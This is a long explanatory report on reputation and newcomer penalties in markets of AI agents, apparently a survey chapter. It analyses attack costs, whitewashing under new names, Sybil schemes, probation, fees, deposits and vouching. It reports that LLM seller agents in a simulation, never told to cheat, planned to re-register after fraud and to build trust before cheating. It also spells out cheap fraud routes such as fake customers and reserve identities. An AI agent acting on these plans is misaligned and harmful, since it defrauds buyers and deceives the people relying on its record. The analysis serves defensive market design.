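| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 | $289 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 | $289 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 | $291 |

Amplified flow is about as accurate as collaborative filtering (the 0.4-point difference is about three buyers), but capturing first place with every buyer costs an attacker 23 times as much. The paper also reports a slightly higher accuracy, 23.6%, for a version of amplified flow that uses the logarithm of the dollars paid, but the attack costs in the table are for the version that uses dollars plus fees.

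Plain maximum flow has the strongest guarantee but makes poor recommendations. For 78% of buyers, it gave several sellers the same rating because the buyer's spending capped them all. The usage count looks secure only for the top rank, since an attacker would have to pay 12.8 million fees to overtake the most-used seller. A place in the top 25 costs $310, and a buying agent that compares several offers may look that far down.

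The $8,259 is about $10 per buyer, or 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. The attack costs so little per buyer because one payment to a popular seller counts with everyone who uses that seller.

An attacker can also pick its victims. The largest buyer had spent $12,612 in 90 days, or about $140 a day, and a cheat could become its first recommendation for $291. If the cheat diverted all of that buyer's spending, it would recover the cost in a little over two days. The price depends on the ratings of the honest candidates the cheat has to beat, so a large budget doesn't automatically protect a buyer. Reaching first place with the 79 largest buyers, who did 91% of the spending, costs $5,490 under amplified flow and $53 under collaborative filtering. Anduin makes these attacks far more expensive than its rival does, but $291 won't deter a cheat that can expect a few large orders.

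### What the buyers' choices measure

A buyer in this test may have chosen its next seller on price, or because that seller came first in a public directory. If many buyers use the same directory, a rating can predict their choices well by reproducing the directory's order, even if the best seller is listed last. The test also can't show whether the buyer was happy with the purchase.

Just over half of the buyer–seller pairs in the data had only one payment between them. Anduin counts even a single payment as a recommendation and has no way to record complaints.

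Counting the number of different days on which a buyer paid a seller gave the best results, with the amplified flow's first recommendation right for 25.5% of buyers. Payments on several days are also a better sign of satisfaction than a single payment. Faking ten days of purchases takes ten days as well as some fees. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of their main attack tests because they could not put a dollar price on the waiting.

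### Where the proof stops protecting buyers

The proof assumes that no honest customer has paid the attacker. Ramji and colleagues argue that any such payment would reflect genuine service. But an x402 buyer pays before it receives anything, so a seller of filler also collects payments from honest customers. If a victim has also paid Alder, the victim's payment to Cedar raises Cedar's rating with the importer. Cedar's first frauds therefore help it find more victims, at no cost to its principal.

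The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the importer already uses. Suppose Cedar's principal runs a second agent that once did an honest $5 job for the importer. The principal can create 100 fake customers that each pay that agent $5 and Cedar $5. All the money returns to the principal, so the scheme costs only the 200 fees, or $3.40. Under the sum or the amplified flow, Cedar's rating rises to 100 × $5 = $500. Plain maximum flow would hold it at $5, so it is worth keeping as a cap on the more accurate variants. A buyer's software could also ignore routes through sellers with which the buyer has little history, though it would then reach fewer new sellers.

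The same payments to Alder support every seller from which the fake customers later "buy", a problem Stannat and colleagues found with maximum flow in general. If buyers learn to avoid Cedar, its principal can register another seller and give it the same rating for a few more fees, until the original payments fall outside the 90-day window. The theorem prices each rating separately, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of ten frauds under ten names.

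Finally, the paper counts every payment to an honest seller as a loss, although the attacker gets something in return, such as a translation from Alder. If the principal behind the attack needs translations anyway, or can resell them, the attack's real cost is less than the $8,259 in the table.

### Christiano's guarantee for honest agents

Anduin limits the reach of a forged rating. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes a system that limits the harm dishonest members can do to honest ones.

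The motivating example is a game of favours. In each round, two agents are chosen at random, and one can give up 1 unit of payoff to do the other a favour. The favour yields either 0 or a larger amount, ρ, with an average of 1 + ε. When the recipient reports a benefit of 0, other agents cannot tell whether the favour failed by chance, the giver never did it, or the recipient is lying.

If the honest agents knew one another, they could trade favours among themselves and ignore everyone else. Christiano's protocol does almost as well without knowing who is honest. When N agents play T rounds, the honest agents' total payoff is at least

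(payoff from dealing only with one another) − C × ρ × (N × T²)^(1/3),

where C is a constant that the analysis leaves unspecified. This holds on average, whatever the dishonest agents do and even if they are the majority. It also holds at the same time for every group that follows the protocol, so buyers with incompatible tastes can share one system.

Over k rounds, each agent's loss is Cρk^(2/3). This grows more slowly than k, so the average loss per round falls. Ignoring C, it is 10% of ρ after 1,000 rounds and 1% after a million. Christiano also proves that some loss is unavoidable, because honest agents have to deal with dishonest ones to identify them. In the worst case, no protocol can reduce the loss per agent below the order of ρk^(1/2).

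A central program keeps a probability for each pair of agents and uses it to decide whether they should deal with each other when they meet. All the probabilities start at 1. After each deal, the agents report what they gained or lost, and a learning algorithm adjusts the whole table, raising the probabilities within groups that do well together and lowering those between agents that do badly. No probability can fall below a small minimum. A newcomer in Cedar's position would therefore get work at once and always have some chance of getting more, whereas under Anduin it would have no rating.

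The protocol also uses an internal currency to stop agents from collecting favours without returning them. Each agent starts with some, and the recipient of a favour pays the giver. Simple versions failed because manipulators could hoard the currency until honest agents ran out and had to stop dealing. Christiano solves this by valuing the currency by its logarithm. As an agent's balance falls, each unit becomes more valuable, so smaller transfers settle its debts and the balance never reaches zero.

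The guarantee holds only if agents can prove that a message is theirs, which signatures make possible, and can broadcast reports to everyone. Honest agents must also report their payoffs truthfully, and the payoffs must fit one of three patterns: the two sides can pay each other to even out their gains, they expect equal gains, or only one side has anything at stake, as when a shop doesn't care who buys from it.

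Self-interested agents are less likely to report truthfully than to meet the other conditions, because an agent that understates its gain owes its partner less. Christiano notes that others would soon refuse to deal with habitual liars, but a known result in economics rules out any version that keeps the full guarantee and always makes honesty the best strategy.

The protocol also needs far more interactions than most agents have had. Suppose half of all agents are honest, and a favour that costs 1 yields 3 half the time, so ε = 0.5 and ρ = 3. If C is 1, an honest agent's guaranteed gain after k rounds per agent is 0.25k − 6k^(2/3), which is negative until k reaches 13,824. Christiano estimates that plausible cases need tens of thousands of interactions per user, and that a tighter analysis might bring this down to hundreds. The x402 buyers in Anduin's 90-day sample averaged about 179 payments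 each. The importer would also need a different tool to choose among translators, since the protocol only judges whether a proposed deal should go ahead.

The protocol also doesn't stop mass Sybil attacks. The bound limits the harm from each dishonest account, so an attacker with a thousand accounts can do a thousand times as much. Fake accounts can also weaken the guarantee by inventing deals among themselves, because the permitted loss grows with the total number of rounds. Christiano suggests requiring a deposit that covers any damage a new member could do and refunding it if the deal goes well. Cedar would have to deposit at least $40 to win the importer's contract, which pays $30.

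## Why new agents are penalised

EigenTrust gives Cedar a score of zero, and Anduin gives it no rating. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved that where new names are free, no stable set of rules does much better than one that treats every newcomer, honest or not, badly for a while. Designers still work from this result. For example, *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) accepts dues for newcomers as an inherent social cost in a network where an identity is only a public key.

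### A game with disposable names

The model has a community of M members. In each round, it pairs them at random, and the two members of each pair choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. The table gives a member's own payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Member cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Member cheats | 2 | 0 |

Cheating always pays 1 more than cooperating, but two cooperators do better than two cheats. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

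After each round, a fraction α of the members leave for reasons unrelated to the game, and as many newcomers arrive. A member therefore stays for 1/α rounds on average, and it cares about its total payoff. Everyone can look up what each name has done. But any member can take a new name for free, and nobody can then tell it from a real newcomer. With a small probability ε, a member does the opposite of what it intended. The average payoff per round measures how well the community does, from 0 if everyone always cheats to 1 if everyone always cooperates.

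If names were permanent, a mild rule would be enough to sustain cooperation. Members cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except those who broke the rule in the previous round. Cheating raises a member's payoff by 1 now but lowers it by 2 in the next round, so nobody cheats on purpose. If 1% of moves are mistakes, the average payoff is at least 0.98.

This rule fails if members can change their names freely. A member can then cheat in every round under a new name and earn 2 each time from partners who trust newcomers, while an honest member earns 1.

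A threat of collective punishment could replace the rule. If everyone responds to the first offence by cheating permanently, nobody wants to commit it. But then a single mistake ends all cooperation. A milder punishment that lasts only a few rounds fails in a large community. With 10,000 members and an error rate of 1%, about 100 mistakes happen in every round, so the punishment would never stop.

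### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick propose a rule they call "paying your dues". When an established member meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established member may cheat it. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do two established members. Everyone cheats a member who has broken these rules, so that member is better off taking a new name and paying dues again.

The dues last only one round. To limit the waste, established members collect them in only some rounds, which a public random signal selects. Suppose α = 0.1, the community is large and mistakes are very rare. A cheat gains 1 and has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round. If that is a dues round, the cheat's new name costs it 2 when it meets an established member, who cheats it, and 1 when it meets another newcomer, whom it could otherwise have cheated. Since a tenth of the members are newcomers,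 the average loss is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. If q is the share of rounds with dues, cheating doesn't pay as long as

0.9 × q × 1.9 ≥ 1,

so q must be at least 0.585. For any α, the minimum is 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

If established members collected dues in only 40% of rounds, a cheat would gain 1 but lose only 0.68 on average, so whitewashing would be profitable. If they collected dues in every round, newcomers would pay 71% more than deterrence requires.

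At q = 0.585, a newcomer loses about 1.05 in its first round. It recovers about half of this later by collecting dues from others. The rest is lost to the whole community, because the newcomer loses 2 when an established member cheats it and the established member gains only 1. The average payoff per round is

1 − α/(2 − α),

or about 0.95 when α = 0.1.

In practice, the penalties for newcomers are usually less crude. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's check to clear before shipping, and new sellers who had to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

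### Why gentler rules fail

Their theorem implies that a community can gain little by avoiding penalties on real newcomers, even though punishing them seems wasteful when they have done nothing wrong. If α is below 0.3, no equilibrium can keep the average payoff above 1 − α/(2 − α) by any fixed margin once mistakes are rare enough and the community is large enough for many mistakes to happen each round.

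The proof first shows that established members must earn more than newcomers, by enough that nobody wants to cheat and return as a newcomer. In a large community, newcomers have to earn less in practice, round after round, even if nobody cheats on purpose. A rule that mistreats newcomers only after a round in which someone cheated would not avoid this, because someone cheats by mistake in almost every round, and one more offence hardly changes how newcomers fare in the next. A few members' offences might have an unusually large effect, but those members' share of the community shrinks towards zero as the number of mistakes grows.

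The second part of the proof shows how to create this gap with the smallest combined loss. When an established member cheats a cooperating newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the established member gains 1, which puts them 3 apart for a combined loss of 1. If two newcomers cheat each other instead, each falls only 1 behind the established members, for a combined loss of 2. Dues already use the method with the smaller loss, so a rule that allowed noticeably more cooperation would leave the gap too small. Friedman and Resnick also consider it less efficient than dues to start newcomers on small deals, because nobody receives the value of the larger deals they miss.

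The result needs free names, mistakes and a large community. Without mistakes, collective punishment would produce full cooperation, and in a community of ten, one cheat might change everyone's behaviour. (A few malicious members have the same effect as mistakes.)

The size of the loss also depends on the game's rule that members cannot pay each other. Where payment is possible, if Cedar does an honest job for $30 instead of $40, the importer gains the $10 that Cedar gives up, so no value is lost overall. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every market must lose value, but Cedar is still $10 worse off.

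Later studies modelled players who copy the most successful strategy instead of calculating their own. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang set whitewashers against members who help anyone in good standing and help strangers with probability p. When half the members started in good standing, the whitewashers won whenever p was 0.5 or more. A low p could drive them out, but the average payoff of the remaining members was proportional to p. Lowering p from 0.8 to 0.4 to get rid of whitewashers would therefore halve that payoff for as long as p stayed at 0.4, even after the whitewashers had gone.

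A simulation in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) looks like an exception. It modelled 100 members sharing files, where the recipient of a file gains 7 points and the giver loses 1. Cooperation collapsed when members always helped strangers. Always refusing strangers worked if members shared their records, but only because some members helped everyone at the start. Helping strangers about as generously as recent strangers had helped others worked as well as refusing them, as long as less than about 10% of the population changed after each transaction.

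This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the simulated members copied successful strategies rather than looking for the best moment to cheat. A calculating cheat could wait until recent strangers had behaved well and then exploit the trust those strangers had earned. The adaptive policy may still be good enough against cheats that don't plan ahead.

### How long probation must last

A simpler example shows how the length of probation depends on the gain from cheating. Suppose an established agent can gain 3 extra by cheating once, and a newcomer earns 1 less per round than an established agent. An agent that cheats and returns under a new name loses 1 in each round of its new probation. If it is certain to stay in the market and values later income as much as present income, probation must last at least 3/1 = 3 rounds to cancel the gain. After only two rounds, the agent would still be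 1 ahead.

Probation must also limit how much newcomers can take. An agent that cheats in its first round and starts again loses only one round of progress, so cheating in that round must not gain it more than 1. The limit rises to 2 in the second round and 3 in the third. A discount sets no such limit. Cedar could sell the importer filler for $30, keep $29 and come back the next day under another name, without ever finishing probation. The Magic traders' custom works better because a newcomer who has to send their card first can't keep both cards.

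Honest newcomers also go through the three rounds of probation and lose 3 each, even if nobody has cheated for years. If probation deters every cheat, only honest newcomers bear this loss.

The total cost depends on turnover. An agent that may soon leave has less reason to fear a long probation, since it may not be there to serve it. If a fraction α of agents leave after each round, the number of rounds n has to satisfy

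(1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)ⁿ ≥ 3.

| Agents leaving per round | Rounds of probation needed | Share of agents on probation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 4% |
| 5% | 4 | 19% |
| 10% | 4 | 34% |
| 20% | 7 | 79% |
| 25% or more | No length is enough | |

In a market of 1,000 agents, newcomers together lose 39 per round at 1% turnover and 790 at 20%. Higher turnover brings in more newcomers, and eventually each also has to serve a longer probation. At 25%, the operator would have to make each round of probation harsher, because extending it no longer helps. Using a different model, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2006) similarly found in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* that a penalty on everyone who joins does serious damage only when turnover is high.

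### Necessary and excessive penalties

The penalty on new agents only needs to be large enough to make it unprofitable to cheat and return under a new name. A larger penalty harms honest newcomers more without deterring any more cheats. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) makes this a design rule by giving newcomers the highest starting reputation at which a new name is still worth less to a cheat than the trouble of acquiring it. If a new name already costs $10 in fees, for example, the penalty can be $10 smaller.

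With the earlier prices, Cedar's dues came to $80 if buyers ranked sellers by the Beta mean and $280 if they used the lower bound. A seller gains $34 by cheating on one contract, so if buyers drop it after the first offence, dues of $34 are enough to deter cheating and both figures are excessive. But if buyers drop a seller only when its share of good ratings falls below 90%, an agent with Alder's record could cheat twelve customers before that happened. It would gain an extra 12 × $34 = $408, so even dues of $280 would be too low.

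The penalty newcomers need to face therefore depends on how much an established agent can take through fraud before buyers react. If buyers stopped dealing with Alder after two proven frauds, dues of $68 would be enough. This stricter treatment would save Cedar at least $212 compared with the lower bound.

Some newcomer penalties do not depend on how much an agent could gain by cheating. Under the Anduin rules of Ramji and colleagues, for example, a seller of one-cent lookups waits as long for a first rating as a seller of $10,000 contracts, which has far more to gain by cheating.

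### Paid entry

The simplest way to avoid mistreating newcomers is to charge for each name. Everyone can then trust newcomers immediately, because a cheat who returns under a new name has to pay again. Unlike a deposit, a fee doesn't require an authority to decide who cheated, which Friedman and Resnick count as an advantage.

In their game with α = 0.1, the fee must be at least 1/0.9 = 1.11, because a cheat gains 1 and has a 90% chance of needing another name. The operator could share the fees among the existing members, who would on average get back what they paid. But members might then stay only to collect their share, and those who expect to leave soon would not recover the fee. If the operator keeps the money or gives it to charity, these incentives disappear, but people who value the community at less than the fee stay away.

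No single fee suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which wealthy members care only a hundredth as much about money as poor ones. The fee would have to be at least 111 to deter the wealthy from cheating, but a poor member can expect to earn only about 10 during its whole stay. In the translation market, a $34 fee would exclude a student who wants to do three jobs at a profit of $5 each, but it would not deter a company that could make $1,000 from one fraud.

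Discounts can exclude people in the same way. If Cedar's costs are $35 a job, like Alder's, it loses $5 on every $30 contract. Over a probation of 28 such jobs it would lose $140 in cash, which an honest business with no savings may not have.

### Identifiers issued once per person

Friedman and Resnick prefer their second remedy, an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given community and that doesn't reveal their real name. People can still join under ordinary free names, but other members cheat anyone who does, so everyone has a reason to use the identifier. Members can then trust newcomers and limit the punishment of offenders to a short period, as they could if names were permanent.

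The scheme uses blind signatures, which let someone sign a message without seeing it. It works like an envelope lined with carbon paper:

1. Cedar's principal signs the outside of the empty envelope with its real name, and only then puts in the carbon paper and a sheet with a new identifier.
2. An intermediary checks the name and makes sure that this person has not had an identifier before.
3. The intermediary signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet.
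4. The principal takes out the sheet, which now carries a valid signature that anyone can check.

The intermediary knows that the principal has an identifier but not which one. It might still guess which one if a new identifier appeared in the market a minute later, so the principal should wait a random time before using the identifier.

Limiting each person to one identifier requires a reliable register of real identities and an intermediary that never issues anyone a second identifier. Since competing issuers would have to share their lists, Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the right to be the only issuer and auditing the winner. A cheat might borrow other people's identities, although Friedman and Resnick expect most people to refuse to lend theirs.

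Someone has to decide how large a community one identifier should cover. If one identifier covers every auction site, a cheat's bad record follows them to all of them, but the shared identifier also connects activities that honest people want to keep apart. For example, a seller of sex toys may not want to sell children's toys under the same identifier.

This remedy excludes AI agents without a principal and people who cannot prove their identity to the register, but unlike a fee, it doesn't exclude the poor as such. Because one person can own several companies, the register would also have to identify each company's owners.

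### What changes for AI agents

The theorem's conditions fit agent markets well. Chiu and colleagues describe job sites for agents that appeared in early 2026, such as ClawGig and WORQ, where joining is easy, verification is limited and clients find it hard to judge an agent without a work history. But agents can run many identities at once, work faster than people and change their software often. The effects of these differences are deduced from the model rather than measured.

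*Holos* (2026) tested newcomers in a simulated agent market by adding one excellent and one weak agent halfway through. The excellent agent's credit rose quickly and it soon received more work than the others, while the weak agent's credit fell. This is encouraging for capable newcomers, but the experiment didn't test whether the weak agent could recover by returning under a new name.

*Tempting the Agent* points out that software can automate creating and running many identities. A principal could put 100 names through probation at the same time and hold them in reserve. This doesn't make fraud profitable if each name loses 3 during probation and each fraud gains 3 but uses up one name. But a probation that consists only of waiting fails, because 100 names can complete it as quickly as one.

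The effect of the dues also depends on who receives them. The model assigns a newcomer's partners at random, but in an open market Cedar could sell its discounted translations to other accounts of the same principal. The principal would then lose nothing on the discount and would pay only a transaction fee of about two cents for each round of probation.

A principal with many names can also protect its best one by using the others for jobs it may botch. This brings it closer to the situation in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024), where members can delete individual ratings and others cannot see how many are missing. Because a member can always delete its latest rating, its prospects never get worse. It behaves well only while a good rating could still improve them, and if members live long enough, they almost always cheat. Dues prevent this only because a cheat that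 drops its name loses its good ratings too.

In the model, probation lasts for a set number of rounds, however long each round takes. An agent that finishes a job every ten minutes completes a three-round probation in half an hour, so an honest newcomer hardly has to wait. The penalty still deters as well as a slower one if the agent loses the same income.

However, the penalty adds up slowly when jobs are small. If an agent gains $34 by cheating on a contract and then serves its probation by selling one-cent lookups at a discount of a fifth of a cent, it must sell 17,000 lookups before the discounts cancel its gain. The model also assumes that everyone knows about a fraud before the next round begins, so complaints must keep pace with the work. If the importer takes a week to discover a mistranslated clause, an agent that works around the clock at ten minutes a job will have done about 1,000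 more jobs by then.

Probation that lasts a fixed number of days can easily penalise fast agents too much. An agent that does 100 jobs a day at a $1 discount each gives up $3,000 in 30 days, far more than it takes to deter a $34 fraud.

**Honest replacement of software.** If an operator restarts the record whenever the software changes, every update creates a newcomer. If principals replace their agents' software after ten rounds on average, turnover is at least 10% per round even if no principal leaves. In the example above, about a third of all agents would then be on probation at any time. An operator can avoid most of this probation by attaching penalties and dues to a verified principal, who then pays dues once, on arrival. Buyers may still want to test the new software before giving it a contract, but the test only has to show whether the software can translate.

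## Admitting new agents at lower cost

Friedman and Resnick proved that some penalty on newcomers is unavoidable when agents can freely take new names. A designer can still choose what form the penalty takes and who bears it. That choice matters only if penalties keep out agents that would have done good work, and the best evidence that they do comes from a market for human workers.

### What a first rating is worth

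*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014) reports a field experiment on oDesk, an online marketplace for remote clerical and programming work. Pallais invited data-entry workers to apply for a job of up to ten hours, copying census records into a spreadsheet. Of the 3,767 applicants who asked for $3 an hour or less, Pallais hired 952 at random and used the other 2,815 for comparison. Those who did the work received a public rating from 1 to 5, based on their speed, accuracy, punctuality and attention to instructions. Half of the hired workers could receive only a bland comment with their rating. In the other half, anyone rated 4 or higher got a comment describing their performance.

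Among applicants who had never had an oDesk job, 12% of those Pallais did not hire found work there in the next two months, and they earned $10 on average. Among those who were hired and received a bland comment or none, 30% found work and average earnings were $27, not counting the experimental job itself. Each hire cost Pallais an average of $16.64. Across all the hired workers, experienced or not, later earnings rose by about $20 over two months and $66 over six.

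The timing suggests that the workers benefited from the rating rather than from being hired. Other employers could see at once that these workers had been hired, but could not see their ratings until nine to 11 days later. The hired workers won no more outside jobs than the comparison group while the job lasted, but they won more in the week after their ratings appeared. A comment showing that a worker had missed the deadline reduced that worker's earnings over two months by $35, while one showing that the worker had met it added $24. Experienced workers gained nothing from one more bland comment, but detailed comments raised their average earnings from $101 to $187.

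Pallais argues that employers try out too few beginners because an employer who tries one out pays for information that every other employer can then use. The same applies to the importer, which would risk $30 to find out whether Cedar translates well, and its competitors could then use the result. Testing software can be cheaper than testing a person, and buyers can learn about every copy of the same program from one test, at least until the next update.

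Other parts of the experiment don't carry over to agents. Pallais could treat each applicant as one person, whereas an operator that offered a paid job to every new agent would soon get applications from thousands of identities created by a few principals. oDesk also did not allow negative wages, so beginners could not pay for a trial, whereas an agent's principal could. Finally, the experiment was about ability, and ten hours of careful typing is weak evidence of how someone will behave when fraud would pay well. Even so, the result gives designers reason to doubt that good newcomers will eventually be noticed.

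### A floor under every score

Any method of admission has to work against cheats that know the rules. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market where the buyers and sellers all ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Ratings were the only check on the sellers, and nobody told them to cheat. The researchers asked the sellers about their plans and detected an intention to return under a new identity in 63% of cases. In 43%, sellers planned to cheat in the opening rounds, before ratings appeared, and in 23% they planned to build trust on cheap items and then cheat on expensive ones. These were plans in a simulation with five runs, but they are the obvious attacks to prepare for.

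The oldest defence is to start everyone at the bottom. In Sporas, a system that Zacharia and Maes designed for anonymous communities, a new user has a score of 0 out of 3,000, and no rating can take anyone below 0, so a cheat never gains points by taking a new name. A rating W, from 0.1 for terrible to 1 for perfect, changes a score R by about

(1/θ) × (the rater's own score) × (W − R/3,000),

where θ controls how many ratings the system remembers. (Another factor slows the changes for users with very high scores.) If θ = 10, a perfect rating from a customer with the maximum score lifts Cedar from 0 to 300, and seven of them take it past 1,500. If the customers' own scores are 1,500, Cedar needs 14.

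Praise from a new account has no effect because the rater's score is 0. For the same reason, no one's score could rise in a market where everyone had 0, and Zacharia and Maes began one of their simulations with all users at 300.

This protection also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, which Zacharia and Maes call the system's major limitation. Nor does the floor stop whitewashers from cheating under each new name if some buyers will hire sellers with a score of 0.

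A high starting score, by contrast, can let an agent escape a penalty by registering again under a new name. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* gives a new agent a reputation of 2/3 as a reporter of misconduct. One false report lowers it to 1/2, and the agent then needs two accurate reports to return to 2/3. Registering again would restore the score immediately, so this starting score suits closed groups whose members cannot change their names.

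### Small jobs first

Buyers can hire newcomers more safely if the system limits how much they can lose to each one. *AgentValve* is a protocol that decides whether a payment may go ahead. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives an equal amount of trust from a "TrustRoot", an agent that the system assumes to be honest. If Cedar pays $5, buyers can together have at most $5 at risk with it at any time. When a customer reports a good job, the system frees the trust tied up by the payment and adds a direct link from the customer to Cedar, worth the price of the job. If Cedar's customers are all well connected, it can do jobs for $5, $10 and $20 in turn. It then has 5 + 5 + 10 + 20 = $40 of trust, more than enough for the importer's $30 contract.

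A bad report destroys the trust that supported the payment on every link between the buyer and the seller, so the agents in between share the loss. If the buyer reports nothing, the system frees that trust but adds none. An honest newcomer therefore gains no trust from buyers who don't report.

A whitewasher that steals $5 from its first customer gains nothing, because it paid $5 to enter and must pay another $5 for its next name. It gains more by completing the three small jobs honestly and then stealing $40. A wealthy rival could also buy up the places, because each TrustRoot has a fixed budget for newcomers. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, buyers' possible losses stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $5 job but too much for a one-cent lookup.

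Small jobs can also earn an agent trust for work that it has never done. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) analyses systems that use an agent's record in one skill to estimate another. Suppose an agent has done B menus with average success m and n contracts with average success c, and a menu counts for a fraction β of a contract. The estimate for contracts is

(βBm + nc) / (βB + n).

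If the agent has never translated a contract, n = 0, and the estimate reduces to m. One perfectly translated menu therefore gives the agent a perfect score for contracts, whatever the value of β, and limiting the number of menus that count doesn't help. The two imaginary jobs in the Beta score largely fix this. With β = 0.05, one perfect menu gives a score of 1.05/2.05 = 0.51. A thousand would still give 0.98, so the operator now has a reason to limit how many count.

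### Reserved trial traffic

An operator can send a fixed share of jobs to agents without a record, as EigenTrust does 10% of the time. Buyers who receive bad work lose money on these trials unless the operator refunds them from a charge on all sales. The operator can also give the same job to an established agent, which doubles the price but protects the buyer and gives the operator a second result to compare with the new agent's.

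Whitewashers can take trial jobs away from honest newcomers. If a market divides 100 trial jobs a day equally among 20 honest newcomers, each gets five. If a cheat then registers 80 names, the cheat gets 80 of the jobs and each honest newcomer gets one. The market therefore needs to limit the trial jobs each principal can receive or charge for each name.

### Vouching by established agents

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* describes a network that charges no entry fee and lets anyone with a key read, but a newcomer who wants a reputation normally needs an existing member or an institution to vouch for them. A member who vouches locks up part of their own reputation for a fixed period and loses it if the network punishes the newcomer for running fake identities or colluding. Members can vouch for only a few newcomers a year, and newcomers cannot vouch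 for anyone during their probation.

A whitewasher needs a new sponsor for each new identity, or an established identity of its own to sacrifice. Honest newcomers who know nobody are at a disadvantage, although the design also accepts proof that an identity belongs to a unique person, or recognition earned from independent members. The sponsor loses nothing if the newcomer merely does bad work, so a translation market would have to extend the penalty to fraud against customers.

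On oDesk, established workers ran agencies that endorsed beginners for a share of their earnings. Pallais cites research by Stanton and Thomas, who found that agency members were much more likely to get a first job and earned more in it. The advantage disappeared once employers could see the workers' own ratings. A newcomer that can leave the agency therefore pays for the endorsement only while it is useful.

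### Deposits, tests and proofs

A deposit protects the importer without requiring any information about Cedar's past. When Lei and colleagues let sellers back their listings with a deposit that a deceived buyer could claim, the average number of misrepresented sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. In a price war, however, sellers under pressure cheated about as often with deposits as without them.

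A deposit ties up the newcomer's cash. An employer who can keep a worker's deposit also has an incentive to report that the work was bad, which Pallais mentions as another reason employers seldom take deposits. A program can hold a deposit safely, but it can't verify that the importer's complaint about a translation is honest. A whitewasher loses its deposit only when a buyer notices the fraud and complains successfully, so subtle mistranslations remain profitable.

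Certified tests cost less but give the buyer less information. oDesk offered about 300 multiple-choice tests in subjects such as written English and Microsoft Word, and workers could post the results on their profiles. The inexperienced applicants in Pallais's study had passed 2.7 of these tests on average, yet only 12% of those she did not hire found work within two months. Tests may miss reliability and effort, which a finished job reveals. They also don't stop a capable whitewasher, which can pass again under each new name. It can also take the test with an expensive model and then work with a cheap one, unless the certificate is tied to the software.

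Cryptography might let an agent prove a particular claim instead of showing a history. CCTI, the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure, announced its launch in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a British research agency. In its example, a manufacturer's agent is considering an unknown supplier. The supplier's agent says the company meets the specification, has low emissions and is financially sound, but the records are confidential. The centre wants to link such data to its sources and let the supplier prove claims about the data without revealing it. It hypothesises that this will help agents reach agreements.

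The supplier would presumably pay to produce the proofs. A whitewasher could also use them whenever its claims were true. For example, a company could prove that it is solvent and still send filler. The most useful proof would show that Cedar's principal has never dropped a name with a bad record, but this requires a register of principals.

### Exclusion without misconduct

Some agent systems shut out newcomers that nobody suspects of anything. Under the Anduin rules of Ramji and colleagues, a newly listed seller has no rating until a customer who shares a supplier with the importer pays it. Although the accuracy test left out the newest sellers, about 76 of the 813 buyers (9.3%) next paid a seller that Anduin could not have recommended because no chain of payments connected the two. With 15 days of payments instead of 90, the share was 29.5%. These buyers must have found the sellers some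 other way, and an agent that bought only from Anduin's list would have missed them. Its principal should therefore set aside a few purchases for unrated sellers.

Removing suspicious ratings from a registry can also turn established agents back into newcomers. When *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* removed such ratings, most rated agents on BSC and Base had no ratings left. Any honest agent among them would have to rebuild its reputation because of who had rated it.

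In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied exclusion by unwritten rules. Their newcomer, the small language model Gemma 3 4B, answered 50 hard multiple-choice questions and could discuss each one for three rounds with two established agents, which ran on GPT-5 nano. The established agents followed one of 48 arbitrary norms, such as including a light-bulb emoji in every message or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". If the newcomer's last message obeyed the norm, they shared their reasoning. Otherwise they replied "No response." Nobody told the newcomer the norm. It mostly watched at first, then took part more and more often.

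A newcomer that could remember only its last ten discussions answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly, well below its score when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. The researchers then added a second model that rewrote the newcomer's messages to fit in. The most successful method imitated earlier conversations, and its messages obeyed the norm 61% of the time on average. Across all the methods, newcomers followed norms that required an exact count, such as using the word "true" exactly twice, only 17% of the time.

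The newcomers also copied habits that nobody enforced. In one case the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the newcomer's model also treated a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message. The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents habits that took up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers still copied these habits, and even with the strongest model doing the rewriting, accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell by more than half.

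The experiment by Wynn and colleagues shows how badly a newcomer can fare when established agents shun it, though the newcomer here was a weak model. The researchers programmed the refusals, so the experiment doesn't show that agents shun strangers on their own. An unwritten norm also fails as a defence against fraud, because it keeps out honest agents that have never seen the market but lets in returning cheats, which already know what to write. Established agents could avoid most of the harm to newcomers by naming the broken rule when they refuse.

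### Auditing the penalty

Based on the unwritten norm, an operator can check, without collecting any data, whether a penalty burdens a returning cheat at least as much as an honest newcomer. A waiting period fails this check if cheats can keep names in reserve. An operator can drop such a penalty, however small, because it deters nobody.

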